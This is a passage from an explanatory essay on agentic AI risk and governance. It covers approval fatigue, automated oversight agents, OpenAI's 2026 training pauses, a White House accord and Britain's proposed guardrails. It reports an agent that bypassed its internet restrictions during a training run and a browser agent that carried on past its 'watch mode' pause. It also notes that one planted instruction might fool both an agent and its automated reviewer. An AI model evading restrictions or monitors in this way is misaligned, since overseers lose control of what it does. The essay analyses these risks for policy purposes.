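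They also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. Giving away a few pence is only very mildly against one's own interest, so the prediction has not clearly failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The prediction matters because a persuasive system can talk people into granting it permissions.

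### Why owners grant the properties anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on owners wanting to keep permissions tight, but many owners have commercial reasons to loosen them. Meta, for example, describes a coding agent that has access to live systems and that its developers want to use at scale with as little human intervention as possible.

Investors reward self-modification too. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) cites a report that Richard Socher, head of the search company You.com, was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up in this field. The deal could value the start-up at about $4 billion.

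Some researchers have reasons other than profit for building self-improving AI. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, argues that humanity will build it anyway, so careful people should be among those who do. He also thinks it could help make AI development safer. Working on it may be the right choice for one researcher, since abstaining would change little. But if hundreds of researchers reason this way, together they help bring about the outcome each of them thought was inevitable.

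#### Too many requests for approval

The usual compromise is to grant all the properties and have a person approve each risky step. Suppose the e-mail assistant drafts 200 messages a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful draft about once every 50 days. If she approves everything without reading it, she will be right 99.99% of the time and can go weeks without a mistake that would show her she has stopped checking. Approval becomes a formality in this way even for a conscientious person, which fits the earlier warning by Mitchell and colleagues about users who stop paying attention.

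Product designers know about the problem, but their remedies are not always convincing. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. When Willison tried it on an online banking site and on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. He preferred the browser's "logged out mode", which withholds a property outright by giving the agent no access to the user's accounts, and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

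Asking for approval less often would help. In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If an assistant that took 200 actions a day asked for approval only for those, it would make one or two requests a day, few enough for a user to read properly. But something has to identify the irreversible actions, and in Anthropic's study Claude did this. Sending an e-mail is also irreversible, so an assistant that mostly sends messages would still have to ask about most of its actions.

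Companies are instead handing more of the approval to software. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans, which lets the agent proceed without a person approving every step. Meta is studying oversight agents that could take over the supervision its own rule requires. An automated reviewer has the advantage of not getting bored or tired, but if it is a similar model to the agent, with similar faults, the same planted instruction may work on both.

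### Pauses, the accord and the British proposal

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI temporarily withheld some properties from its own models. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused training for the release of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A pause in training stops the company from changing the weights but doesn't remove any ability the models already have.

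OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Without tools, a model can neither gather information nor take unapproved action on its own. The pause is the clearest case of a company acting on the inference that removing one property removes the danger, though OpenAI meant it to last only until additional safeguards were in place.

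On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord does not require companies to withhold any of the four properties from their AI systems. An auditor might discover that a company has given a system too many of them, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

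The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for more on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
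- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace human control, which talk of a tipping point can easily obscure.

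He also cited a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the government believed had involved AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, so it may have been ordinary misuse. If so, the attack is a reason for better security but is little evidence about systems that act without their owners' consent.

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when it hosts the leaders' summit in November 2027. American support is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with Trump's statement that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and reports that the British institute's American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget. Some of the industry is more willing. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive,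 Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require testing, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

| Measure | Property it limits | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Changes to the weights through training | Voluntary, two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Information gathering, unapproved action and changes to the weights | Voluntary, temporary |
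| White House accord | None directly | Voluntary |
| IDAIS red lines | Self-modification, some unilateral action and some competition | A proposal by scientists |
| Manchester Compact | Self-modification and unilateral action, if it follows Burnham's principle | Not yet agreed |

The only measure in the table that restricts information gathering is a temporary pause at one company. This is understandable, because an agent that can't look anything up is of little use. But the other limits then have to work on systems that can read about those limits.

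The compact may also arrive late. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute found the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. At five months per doubling, the tasks will be about five times as long when the leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and the institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
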